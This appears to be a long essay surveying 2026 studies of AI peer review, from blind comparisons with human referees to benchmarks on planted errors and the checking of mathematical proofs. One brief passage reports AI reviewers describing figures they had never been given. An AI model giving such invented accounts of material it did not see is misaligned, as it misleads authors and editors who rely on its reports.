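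GPT-5.5 then compared each human review with Claude's in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. King and Worthington had expected the AI to win in some areas some of the time, but no human review won overall. The matched version won all 134 comparisons, as 字母榜's *陶哲轩尴尬了，哈佛研究显示AI审稿比专家强* (2026) reports, and the tuned version won 132, with the other two undecided.

GPT-5.5 also compared the reviews in seven areas. 新智元 gives these win rates for Claude:

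| Area | Comparisons Claude won |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses | 100% |
| Methods | 100% |
| Sources | 100% |
| Figures and tables | 99% |
| Theory and idea | 92% |
| Framing | 92% |
| Communication | 92% |

Claude's win rates were among the lowest on the paper's idea and framing, where earlier studies found models weakest, but it still won 92% of those comparisons. Without web access, it won only 62% of the comparisons on sources. This supports the idea that models leave out earlier research partly because they can't look it up, and that cause is easy to fix.

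Some of the gap comes from which topics the reviews covered. On figures and tables, the human reviews scored an average of 2.95 out of 10 and Claude's scored 7.57, largely because many human reviewers didn't mention the figures. An expert who thought the figures were fine, or who preferred to spend two pages on the theory, would score lower here without having made a mistake.

Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each, without knowing that an AI had written one of the two reviews. They chose Claude's in 26 of 30 judgements, and one editor chose it all ten times. GPT-5.5 practically always picked Claude's review too, so its 87% agreement with the editors just reflects those same 26 choices. 新智元 nevertheless finds it striking that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 more often than with one another (80%).

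King and Worthington anticipated many of the obvious objections. Claude won all 44 of the pairs that were similar in length. The human reviews still won no comparisons after Claude rewrote them in its own style without changing their points, and their average score fell from 5.93 to 5.87. The matched version scored about as well on papers from 2025 and 2026 as on papers from 2022 and earlier, so Claude probably wasn't just remembering what later publications had said. GPT-5.5 made its overall choices without seeing the papers, but Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that it still chose Claude's review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs when it could read the full manuscript.

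The accuracy check relies less on taste. A model compared statements in the reviews with the manuscripts and marked a statement wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it. One example is a complaint that a paper has no robustness checks when Section 5 describes them. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that 152 of 956 statements in the human reviews were wrong (15.9%), compared with 57 of 1,039 in Claude's matched reviews (5.5%). People who rechecked 90 of these verdicts agreed with 87. In the other three, the model had mistakenly marked Claude's statements wrong.

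That contradicts the AAAI-26 respondents, who thought AI reviews contained more technical errors than human ones. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than any model available for AAAI-26, which may be enough to explain the difference. The two results also concern somewhat different errors. The Harvard check finds false descriptions of a paper but not bad judgements, because no sentence in a manuscript can refute a judgement like "the theory adds little".

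Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects several objections from other researchers. Almost all the papers were quantitative, although King and Worthington describe a wide range that includes purely qualitative work. An LLM drew up the areas for comparison, and nobody checked them against areas people would have chosen. The editors may also not have specialised in the papers' subjects.

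The last objection is the most serious, because the editors hadn't read the papers either. An editor who hasn't read a paper can tell which review is more specific, better organised and more helpful in tone. It is much harder to tell whether a review's main criticism is correct, and nearly impossible to tell whether it overlooked a worse problem. Erz nevertheless believes that LLMs are excellent at reviewing papers and has used them on drafts for years. He mainly objects to the suggestion that they could take over peer review.

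King and Worthington didn't measure whether authors' papers improved after either kind of review, or what would happen if many journals relied on AI. They also had no list of each paper's real faults. GPT-5.5 preferred Claude's account of the weaknesses in 100% of comparisons, but that doesn't show that Claude found the most important one. King runs the institute that operates rapidPeer, a conflict of interest that the two disclosed, though a result favouring AI would do little to promote a service that sells human reviews.

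The study also did not test decisions about publication, since rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to dwell on whether a paper suits a particular journal. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI may now be better at helping authors improve a paper, but wants an accountable person to decide whether it is important enough to publish. This argument is partly about responsibility, and it would still apply if a model's judgement of importance were as good as an editor's.

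### Two journals with opposite results

King and Worthington summarise two other comparisons from 2026, which used ordinary journal manuscripts and reached opposite conclusions. Rajakumar and colleagues studied 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, a medical journal, and found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied substantive points than ChatGPT did. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors at a cardiology journal rate reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews an AI had written. The editors rated Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human reviewers on five of seven criteria.

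One study looked at the points that reviews raised and the other at how good the reviews seemed to editors, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. A fluent, orderly report can earn high marks while covering fewer issues, and a set of blunt human reports might score badly for tone or organisation even if it contains every important objection. Padding alone raised researchers' ratings in the NeurIPS trial, and AI reviews may also be rated higher for being longer.

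The number of reviewers could also matter. Journals commonly ask two or more people to referee a manuscript, so if the *BMJ Open* comparison set several human reports against a single one from ChatGPT, the humans had an advantage. The cardiology study is limited by its small sample of 40 manuscripts and its reliance on the taste of two editors at one journal.

The *BMJ Open* result is more relevant than the Harvard result to the complaint about surface feedback, because it specifically concerns substantive points. However, the *BMJ Open* study tested only ChatGPT. The Harvard study used a stronger model and better-paid human reviewers, and its result makes it doubtful that humans would keep their advantage if the *BMJ Open* study were repeated with the best systems of late 2026.

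## Do AI referees find the errors that undermine a paper?

The Harvard study couldn't show whether Claude or the paid experts had found each paper's worst faults. Tests using papers with known errors come closer to showing this, and medical journals ran them on human referees long before LLMs existed.

### What human referees catch

In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that the medical journal *BMJ* had accepted, then sent it to 420 referees. The 221 who sent in a report mentioned two of the eight on average, and 16% mentioned none.

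In a larger trial, published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent 607 referees for the same journal up to three papers, one at a time. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. Referees found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third, and training some of them in between made little difference. They most often noticed biased randomisation, a way of assigning patients to treatments that isn't really random, but fewer than 40% of the referees who didn't recommend rejection mentioned it.

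A third trial, by William Baxt and colleagues in 1998, came closest to testing whether referees notice a structural error. They invented a study of a migraine drug, put ten major errors in it and sent it to the referees of an emergency-medicine journal. The 203 who responded found about a third of the major errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

Human referees in machine learning may be no better than AI referees at finding these errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an experiment at a large conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

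Journal referees are usually busy volunteers, so these results show what editors normally get. An expert with a week to spare and a reason to be suspicious might find many more errors. The results are still the right comparison for deciding whether an AI referee would improve on current practice. A system that finds 30% of the major errors does about as well as the average journal referee.

### From one error in five to nearly all

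The first LLM results were at roughly that level. For *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), Ryan Liu and Nihar Shah wrote 13 short computer-science papers, each with one deliberate error. GPT-4 found the error in seven. They called this rate comparable to that of human referees in the medical trials, although errors are easier to find in short papers written for a test.

SPOT, a test that Guijin Son and colleagues published in 2025, contains 91 real errors from 83 papers, all serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3, the best model they tried, found 21.1% of them. Across eight runs, models rarely found the same errors again, so a single run that found no errors was weak evidence that a paper had none. These results are now old, and researchers have since tested newer models on SPOT's errors in proofs.

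Only 6.1% of the errors that o3 reported were on SPOT's list, but the list has about one error per paper, so any other genuine mistake that o3 found counted as a false alarm. Federico Bianchi and colleagues avoided this problem in a December 2025 study by asking experts to check the reported errors. They used GPT-5 to search published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and tables that contradict the text. The experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83%.

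The checker reported an average of 5.9 mistakes per paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, up from 3.8 in 2021. Most were minor, though some could have affected a paper's findings. Papers that have passed peer review probably contain more minor mistakes than fatal ones, so this result doesn't necessarily support the common complaint. The study also couldn't show how many serious mistakes the checker missed.

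FLAWS, which Sarina Xi and colleagues published in late 2025, tested whether LLMs can find errors that undermine a paper. The researchers used LLMs to create 713 altered versions of peer-reviewed papers, each with an inserted error designed to invalidate one of the paper's key claims. Five models then ranked the most suspicious passages in each paper. GPT-5, the best of the five, included the right passage in its top ten 39.1% of the time.

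The newest models do far better on the kinds of error that Schroter and colleagues used. Гоменюк (2026) reports in a Russian news article, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, that a team led by Ruslan Rust gave 15 LLMs the papers that the 607 referees had read. The models might have seen those papers or the list of errors in training, so the team also used clinical trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. The models found between 53% and 99% of the errors, compared with about 27% for people. Claude Opus 5.5 found the most, at 99%, and GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%. The models averaged between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per review.

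Even the weakest model found nearly twice as many errors as the human referees. Two other LLMs, Fable 5 and Opus 5, were used to check which errors each review had caught. Both come from the company that makes the best-performing model, but they used a fixed answer key, which leaves less room for favouritism than a general judgement of quality. Гоменюк gives no figure for false alarms.

The bioinformatician Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, accepts that AI is good at spotting errors but thinks this test has little in common with ordinary refereeing in the life sciences. Clinical trials are unusually standardised. A referee knows in advance to ask how the researchers assigned patients to groups and whether an ethics committee approved the study, and two of the error types concerned these points. Referees have no such checklist for an unfamiliar experiment in cell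 biology. Homeniuk goes further and advises researchers to treat the models more like a spell-checker than a replacement for referees. That seems too dismissive of a tool that detects biased randomisation, which many of the *BMJ*'s own referees missed.

### Errors in the equations and errors in the story

A model with a high overall detection rate could still have the weakness people complain about if it catches wrong equations but misses unsupported conclusions. Biswas and colleagues built a test called SPECS that measures the two kinds of error separately. They used it to evaluate the system that had written the AAAI-26 reviews, which survey respondents had praised for finding technical errors and criticised for dwelling on small ones.

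The name stands for story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. "Story" covers the problem a paper sets out to solve, the gap it claims to fill, its main contribution, and whether the evidence supports the whole account. "Evaluations" includes missing comparisons and misread data. GPT-5.4 edited 120 papers from the previous year's conference to create 783 versions, each with one planted error. An LLM judge counted an error as found only if the review explicitly identified it and the judge could point to the relevant passage. People checked 40 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 39.

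The AAAI-26 system uses GPT-5 throughout and works in stages:

1. It converts the paper to text with the equations and tables written out, because GPT-5 misread some of them when it had only the PDF.
2. It examines the story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance one at a time. Each stage has its own instructions and can see what the earlier stages found. The evaluations and correctness stages can run Python code to check calculations, and the significance stage can search the web for related published work.
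3. It combines the findings into a draft review.
4. It rereads the draft against the paper, looking for unsupported claims, factual errors and bad citations, and then writes the final version.

The whole process cost less than a dollar per paper. The table compares it with a single request for a review. For each kind of error, the middle column shows only what the stage checking for it found.

| Planted error in | Single request | Matching stage | Final review |
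|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Presentation | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Story | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Significance | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 61% | 64% |

The first column is good evidence for the complaint. With a single request, the model caught most errors of correctness but only about a third of the errors in the story. The last column suggests that much of this weakness came from how people asked for the review. Examining the story separately nearly doubled the detection rate for those errors and narrowed the gap between story and correctness from 26 percentage points to 9.

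The significance row is harder to interpret, because many of the planted errors may not have deserved a comment. Two people inspected a sample of 35 errors from the whole test and agreed that 22 were worth raising in a review. These included only three of the seven significance errors, and the share was no higher for presentation. A good referee might have noticed the other significance errors and decided to leave them out. The two people agreed that five of the six story errors were worth raising, so the low detection rate for story is more worrying.

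The staged system also dropped some of the errors it had found. Its significance stage caught 82 of the 154 planted errors of that kind, but the final review mentioned only 69, so at least 13 were lost during drafting and revision. Biswas and colleagues report the loss without explaining it. Perhaps the self-critique removed these criticisms as unsupported, since overstated significance is harder to prove than a wrong sign in an equation.

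*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, found a similar gap between technical errors and overblown claims. Its test uses 200 papers with 717 known issues. On average, 11 models found 50% of the issues in formal results but only 35% of the overclaims, which are statements that go beyond the paper's results. Of the 131 overclaims, 21 were missed by all 11 models, and the only serious issue that all 11 missed was also a claim in the prose. Overclaims are easy to miss because nothing in the sentence looks wrong, so the reader has to compare it with what the paper actually showed.

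Journals' publication decisions provide related evidence. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, had GPT-4o referee papers presented at two finance meetings in 2024, then tracked which ones the top three finance journals published over the next two years. Papers that GPT-4o scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to be published, after the researchers accounted for the authors' reputations. All of that predictive value came from GPT-4o's judgements of correctness and exposition. Its judgements of originality and significance did not predict publication, even when its instructions stressed importance. The same pattern held for GPT-5 and for a set of accounting papers.

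Lu and colleagues conclude that LLMs can check whether research is right but can't tell whether it matters. The first claim is persuasive, but the second may be too strong. The organisers of those meetings had presumably rejected many papers that seemed unimportant, which left less variation in importance for GPT-4o to detect. Publication in a top journal is also a noisy measure of whether a paper matters.

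### Distance from the main claim

SPECS sorts errors by kind, not by how much damage they do. *Beyond Imitation*, the study that planted contradictions in conference papers, tried to grade the damage directly. At first, Rachel Teo and her colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite a passage around a random sentence so that it contradicted the rest of the paper. The contradiction sometimes affected a claim in the abstract and sometimes a trivial implementation detail, and they didn't want to count the two equally.

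They therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro draw a map of each paper, with a point for every main claim, lesser claim, piece of evidence, method, theorem and experimental detail, and lines between the points that depend on one another. A point's distance is the smallest number of lines between it and a main claim, so main claims are at distance 0. In the school-water memo, "the filter works" would be at distance 0, the fall from 14 to 9 micrograms would be at distance 1, and the fact that the town tested one tap per school might be at distance 2.

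For each of the 257 papers, the researchers made one altered copy for every distance in the paper's map and planted a single contradiction at that distance. This produced 1,164 altered papers, with distances from 0 to 8. The AI reviewers then wrote ordinary reviews, and o3 judged whether each one had caught the contradiction. o3 almost never credited a review of an unaltered paper with a catch, but in a check on one system it recognised only 87% of the genuine catches, so the reviewers' true catch rates were probably slightly higher than their scores.

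The further an error was from a main claim, the less likely the systems were to catch it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI reviewers saw only small things, as the simple complaint holds.

Repetition could also explain part of the slope. Authors state a main claim in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, but they may mention an experimental detail only once. A contradiction at distance 0 therefore clashes with several other sentences, and a reviewer that only compares sentences would find it more easily without assessing its importance. The test also covers only contradictions, so it leaves out structural errors like the one in the school-water memo. The result is good evidence that models don't overlook central claims, but weaker evidence that they can detect when those claims rest on a bad design.

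*Auditing AI peer reviewers* also tested whether one kind of error distracts a reviewer from another. The severity of the errors in each altered paper varied at random, and the severity of neighbouring errors had no measurable effect on whether a reviewer caught a given one. The researchers couldn't test whether simply having other errors in the paper had an effect, because that would have required copies with a single error each, which they couldn't afford.

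### Harsh verdicts and missed flaws

A referee also has to decide how much the errors matter, and AI referees can be very harsh while missing a serious flaw. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four LLMs, two proprietary and two open, each review 200 articles as if they were new submissions. The articles had all been published in 2026 by 20 leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection, with rates ranging from 17.5% for the most lenient model to 100% for the strictest.

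Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article, chosen to suit its field. The models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. Hamroun describes this as low specificity and low sensitivity, meaning that the models flagged sound papers and missed the flaws in others.

The second half of that is hard to dispute, but the first depends on the doubtful assumption that an article in *Nature* needs no major revision. Bianchi and colleagues found several mistakes per paper in work that had passed peer review, though most were too small to justify a harsh verdict. Human referees can be just as hard on published work. In 1982 Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci reported that they had resubmitted 12 published psychology articles to the journals that had printed them, with invented names and universities. Three journals noticed, and eight of the other nine articles were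 rejected, often for serious flaws of method. The sample was tiny and those journals rejected most submissions anyway, but the result shows that we can't call 75.6% harsh without knowing what human referees would have said about the same 200 articles.

The spread among the models is more damaging than the average. If a model recommends major revision for every paper, its recommendations can't help an editor tell good papers from bad ones, even if its individual comments are sensible.

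Scores can also be uninformative when reviewers do find errors. *PaperAnchor* (2026) put wrong numbers into 60 recent papers and asked Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus to score them out of 100. When a paper had five wrong numbers, more than 90% of reviews quoted at least one of them, but the scores barely fell. For Haiku and Sonnet, the drop was smaller than the usual score difference between two reviews of the same unaltered paper. *PaperAnchor* concludes that the reviewers found the errors but gave them little weight in the scores.

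A review counted as quoting a wrong number if the number appeared anywhere in its summary, weaknesses or questions, so a review would have counted even if the model believed the number and repeated it in the summary. The scores may therefore have stayed the same because the models hadn't noticed anything wrong.

In another part of the study, the researchers removed a paper's experiments and all of its tables. Opus lowered its score by about 6 points, Sonnet by about 2.5, and Haiku not at all. The omission is obvious, and a human referee would presumably reject such a paper immediately. At least for the two smaller models, the score depends very little on whether the paper has any evidence. This matters most for people who have an AI system revise a paper repeatedly and keep the highest-scoring version.

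*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* also found inflated scores and missed errors. Its AI reviewers described figures they hadn't been given. When they did get the figures, they gave slightly higher scores and caught fewer errors.

### Why the detection rates differ so much

These tests report detection rates from 17% to 99%, and the choice of model explains much of this range. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, three leading models given the same instructions differed by about 50 percentage points. Rust's team found a 46-point gap between the best and worst of its 15 models. Of two AI referees on sale in the same month, one can miss fatal errors while the other finds nearly every error.

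But the model can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5 found 39% of the errors in FLAWS and, as part of the AAAI-26 system, 76% of the correctness errors in SPECS. That system's staged process probably helped, as it did within SPECS. The errors also differed. Xi and colleagues wanted errors that would invalidate a claim, whereas the people who checked SPECS thought some of its errors were minor. And FLAWS gave a model ten guesses to locate the faulty passage in a whole paper, while SPECS set no limit on the length of a review.

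The rules for counting a success can change a result as much as a new model would. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the issues in *K2-Horizon*'s test, but the figure fell to 42.0% when it also had to describe each issue correctly and give the right severity. It found every issue in 46% of the papers, but found and described them all correctly in only 12%. An editor who wants a warning that something is wrong with a paper could reasonably use the 77.4% figure, but the 42.0% figure is more useful to an author who wants to know what to fix first.

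Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, propose using LLMs only as error checkers, partly because they fear that full AI reviews will encourage irresponsible use. It is less clear whether models find more errors when asked only for errors than when asked for a full review with a summary, strengths and a balanced tone. SPOT asked only for errors, and even its best model had the lowest detection rate of any study discussed here, probably because its models were old and its errors were real ones that referees had already missed. In SPECS, the full review caught more errors of correctness and evaluation than the specialised stage did, since other stages sometimes noticed them too, but it caught fewer errors of significance. A fair test would give the same model the same papers and change only the request.

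The field matters as well, though nobody has measured by how much. Each set in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* has 15 papers from a single field and a single day. Litvak used only empirical psychology papers and doubts the results would carry over to other fields. Rust's team used clinical trials, whose standard format probably makes them some of the easiest papers to check.

All of these rates also depend on which errors the researchers chose to plant, and nobody knows how common each type is in real papers. Litvak suggests estimating this from the detection rates. If reviewers catch only 10% of a certain type of planted error, real papers probably contain about ten for every one they find. Researchers could then give common errors more weight. The method fails for any type that no system catches, because there are no detections to scale up.

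## Can AI reviewers find the broken step in a proof?

A counterexample ends an argument about whether a theorem is true, while referees can disagree indefinitely about whether a paper is novel. Proofs are also more fragile than most work, because one bad line can leave a theorem unproved. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes how, after a single wrong assertion, each later step can be valid on its own while the argument as a whole is unsound, and the error may not show on the surface.

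In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts describing results by an internal AI model. It withdrew three of them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The mathematics blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that the cause was a sign error.

### A short proof with one bad line

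Here is an invented claim with a proof: for every odd number n greater than 1, n³ − n is divisible by 48.

1. n³ − n = (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), which is the product of three consecutive numbers.
2. Among three consecutive numbers, at least one is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by 6.
3. Since n is odd, n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers. One of them is a multiple of 4, so the product is divisible by 8.
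4. The product is divisible by 6 and by 8, so it is divisible by 6 × 8 = 48.

The claim is false, because n = 3 gives 24, which is not a multiple of 48. The first three lines are correct. Line 4 uses the familiar rule that a number divisible by both a and b is divisible by a × b, but that rule holds only when a and b have no common factor, and 6 and 8 are both even. A reader who tests the claim on n = 7 or n = 9 won't notice the error, because 336 and 720 are multiples of 48.

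A reviewer's suggestion to drop the multiplication signs in line 1 may improve the notation, but the theorem stays false. "Line 4 needs more justification" points to the right place, but the author could respond by quoting the familiar rule and leave the error in. A more useful comment is "Line 4 assumes that 6 and 8 have no common factor. Try n = 3." The author can check this in seconds, and it also suggests the repair, which is to use 3 and 8 instead of 6 and 8 and prove that n³ − n is divisible by 24.

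The author can't tell from the counterexample how much the mistake matters. If the rest of the paper only needs n³ − n to be divisible by 12, the author can change 48 to 24. If the main theorem needs divisibility by 48, its proof fails.

A true theorem can also have a broken proof. If the author had claimed divisibility by 24 and argued "it is divisible by 4 and by 6, so it is divisible by 4 × 6", the claim would be true but the reasoning would be just as bad. Searching for counterexamples to the theorem would not reveal the error, because none exist.

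### How Google's Paper Assistant Tool checks a paper

Google researchers built the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) mainly to find mathematical and logical errors. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, explain that checking a difficult proof can take more reasoning than a model has room for in a single call. Making many separate calls increases the number of false alarms, and several calls may spend their effort on the same pages while neglecting others. PAT therefore coordinates the work in four stages:

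1. A "segmenter" sorts the pages into segments by theme, such as theory or experiments. Segments can overlap, and their pages don't have to be consecutive, so a theorem near the front and its proof in the appendix could go together.
2. The segmenter gives each segment a light, medium or high computing budget, depending on how dense and complex it is.
3. Review agents check the segments. Each concentrates on its own pages but has the whole paper as context, so it can look up what an earlier lemma assumed.
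4. Another agent merges the reports, removes duplicates and searches the web for signs of invention, such as a citation to a theorem that doesn't exist.

Jayaram and colleagues tested PAT on SPOT, the collection of real errors that led to corrections or retractions. They used only the 29 errors in equations and proofs from 26 mathematics and computer-science papers. One call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of these errors (55.2%), and PAT running on the same model found 26 (89.7%).

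One of the papers concerned dual Banach spaces, a topic in functional analysis. The single call accepted a false statement about a class of maps. PAT constructed a counterexample, which exposed a gap that invalidated the paper's main theorem.

Jayaram and colleagues list these results beside SPOT's original best score of 21.1%, but neither is comparable with it. The original score covers all of SPOT's errors, many of which involve images, such as duplicated figures. The original grading also required exact keyword matches, while the new grading accepted any logically equivalent description of the error. Some of the rise from 21.1% to 55.2% is probably real progress, since Gemini 3.1 Pro is newer than the models in the first test, but how much is unknown.

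The comparison between 55.2% and 89.7% is much fairer because the model, papers and grader were the same, and one of the researchers checked every grade. But it covers only 29 errors and measures only recall. PAT also used far more computation than a single model call, so the test can't separate the benefit of dividing up the paper from the benefit of extra computation. Jayaram and colleagues say nearly all the authors would have caught their errors if they had used PAT, which assumes each author would have picked out the right item in PAT's report and believed it.

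### What authors at two conferences reported

Google offered PAT to authors before the submission deadlines of two 2026 conferences, STOC (theoretical computer science) and ICML (machine learning). PAT reviewed more than 4,700 papers, and only the authors saw the feedback. The STOC version checked only mathematical rigour, while the ICML version also commented on experiments. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an older model than the one in the SPOT test. Authors answered a survey afterwards.

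| What authors reported | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| The feedback improved the paper's clarity or readability | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| The feedback was mostly or wholly factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| PAT found theory gaps that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

In the first and last rows, far more authors got clearer prose than a repaired proof. This doesn't support the usual complaint, because almost any draft can be clearer, while many of the proofs presumably had no serious gap to find. For STOC, 11.6% is about 14 authors. One had a bug that had "evaded us for months" and took seven or eight pages of new technical content to fix. Referees rarely check STOC proofs in full, so Jayaram and colleagues think these errors would probably have gone unnoticed.

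They suggest that the ICML figure is higher because papers there may be less rigorous. The 35.4% is also a share of only those authors whose papers contained theory, according to Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*. The two accounts of the ICML survey differ on the share of authors who found the feedback very or mostly helpful (73.3% in the retrospective and 90.7% in the later paper), so the exact percentages warrant some caution.

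Self-selection is a bigger problem. Authors chose whether to use PAT, although at STOC they opted in for more than 80% of papers. They also chose whether to answer the survey, and ICML's retrospective reports 869 responses for about 4,500 papers, or roughly one for every five. An author whose theorem PAT had helped save had more reason to respond than one who got a page of mistaken objections. The STOC results in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) come only from respondents who agreed to let Google publish their answers.

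Even among these respondents, more than two in five at STOC didn't rate the feedback as mostly factual. Authors most often complained about wrong dates and outdated knowledge, misread PDFs, and claims that a sound argument was wrong. Google says it has fixed all but the last. When the programme began, Woodruff warned in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* that PAT sometimes lacked "folklore" results, which specialists know but may never have published, and might therefore object to steps that rely on unstated assumptions. The unstated assumption was the fatal error in the proof about 48, but in a research paper it may be something every specialist would fill in without thinking, and a model without knowledge of the field can't easily tell the difference.

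Other evidence suggests that false alarms are a particular problem in mathematics. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, a panel judged the objections that AI reviewers raised against unaltered papers. For the leading systems, the panel judged 30% of the mathematical objections false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of objections about general issues. The systems with the lowest false-alarm rates raised almost no mathematical objections, so a reviewer can look very reliable partly because it rarely questions the mathematics.

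STOC authors received feedback as a summary, a list of possible mistakes and improvements, and a separate list of minor corrections and typos. Separating the lists is a simple form of prioritisation, but some errors don't fit neatly into either one. PAT often found what Jayaram and colleagues call "mathematically significant typos", such as a missing absolute-value sign or a reversed inequality. The reversed sign in the school-water memo was an error of this kind.

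### Searching for counterexamples

An AI reviewer can also search for a counterexample to a theorem instead of checking its proof. Researchers at MathArena, a project that tests AI on mathematics, had GPT-6.1 Sol do this in October 2026. The model extracted the main theorems from papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before peer review, and searched for an explicit counterexample to each. The counterexamples were then verified and classified by severity. Tim Gehrunger, who worked on the study, summarises it in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026).

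| Worst finding in the paper | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August to September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Edge: the meaning is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |

Nearly two thirds of the earlier papers had a main theorem that was false as written, but most of these faults were small. A divisibility theorem stated for "every number" when the context made it obvious that the author meant "every odd number" would be an edge case. Replacing 48 with 24 would probably count as minor if nothing else in the paper depended on it. Only about one in eleven of the earlier papers with any finding had a major one.

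The rate fell from 6% (39 papers) to 1.5% (two papers). At the earlier rate, the later group would have had about eight, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Gehrunger thinks some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found, which fits what colleagues have told him and would mean that papers are getting better. However, more than a quarter of arXiv papers in the later period acknowledged using AI, and a model may find it harder to spot errors in an argument another model wrote, so the errors may instead be getting harder to see. Checking the later papers another way, ideally with human specialists, would help to decide between these explanations.

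The study's rates count theorems that GPT-6.1 Sol found to be false, so they don't measure how often proofs are broken. A true theorem with an invalid proof would pass, as would a false lemma that the main theorem didn't need. Gehrunger also doesn't say in the summary whether people or models verified the counterexamples, although checking a counterexample is usually much easier than finding one.

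### Tests on proofs that people wrote

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, tested more directly how well AI reads proofs. They collected 100 arXiv mathematics papers whose authors had later posted a correction, containing 109 known errors in total, and asked GPT-5.4 mini to locate the errors.

Researchers compared a plain request to check a proof with a method that first rewrites the proof as self-contained blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. Separate model calls then check whether each argument follows from its premises and meets the conditions of any earlier result it uses. This method is well suited to finding unjustified assumptions. In one AI-written solution to an olympiad problem, an early step showed that a set couldn't contain both a number and its negative. A later step treated this as proof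 that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That doesn't follow, because a set containing 1 and −2 meets the first condition but not the second. The model identified the error when the two statements appeared side by side in one block.

On the arXiv papers, the block method did better than the plain request. But even after eight runs, both missed roughly 40% of the errors. They also reported several problems per paper that weren't on the list, though some of those may be real. GPT-5.4 mini is a small model, and stronger ones now exist.

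The scoring was generous in one respect, since a model got credit for naming the right lemma even if it gave the wrong reason. It also gave every error the same weight, although the authors' notes show that some errors were much more serious than others. One author corrected a calculation in a lemma and reported that the main results were unchanged. Another wrote that a lemma's proof was wrong, that this affected the main result, and that "we do not know whether it is true".

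Barkallah and colleagues ran a smaller test on 16 AI-written proofs in which mathematicians had identified 24 errors. They counted an error as found only if the AI reviewer explained it correctly. GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors in one run with the block method and 54% with a plain request, and about three quarters of its objections were right in both cases. Because the proofs were written by AI, the results may not carry over to human work.

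In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed on the quality of a student's proof 87% of the time, but an LLM agreed with the graduate assistants only 67% of the time. On one later part of a problem, which depended on earlier parts, the assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time and with the LLM 33% of the time.

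When the human graders disagreed, often one of them had missed an error. The LLM tended to disagree because it marked students down for leaving out steps that the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for taking a different approach from the instructor's solution. A grader like that might fault line 3 of the proof about 48 for not showing that one of two consecutive even numbers is a multiple of 4, which is of little use to a student whose actual mistake is in the next line.

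### What computer-checked proofs reveal

A much stricter check is formalisation, which means translating the proof into a programming language such as Lean, in which a computer can verify every logical step. Lean won't accept the use of a rule unless its conditions are proved. In the proof about 48, it would accept the first three lines, once someone had written them out in enough detail, and then require a proof that 6 and 8 have no common factor.

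The largest example is the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents that translated the proof into Lean in 24 days. They found many errors in the published arguments, mostly minor ones such as typos, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses. Another 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy.

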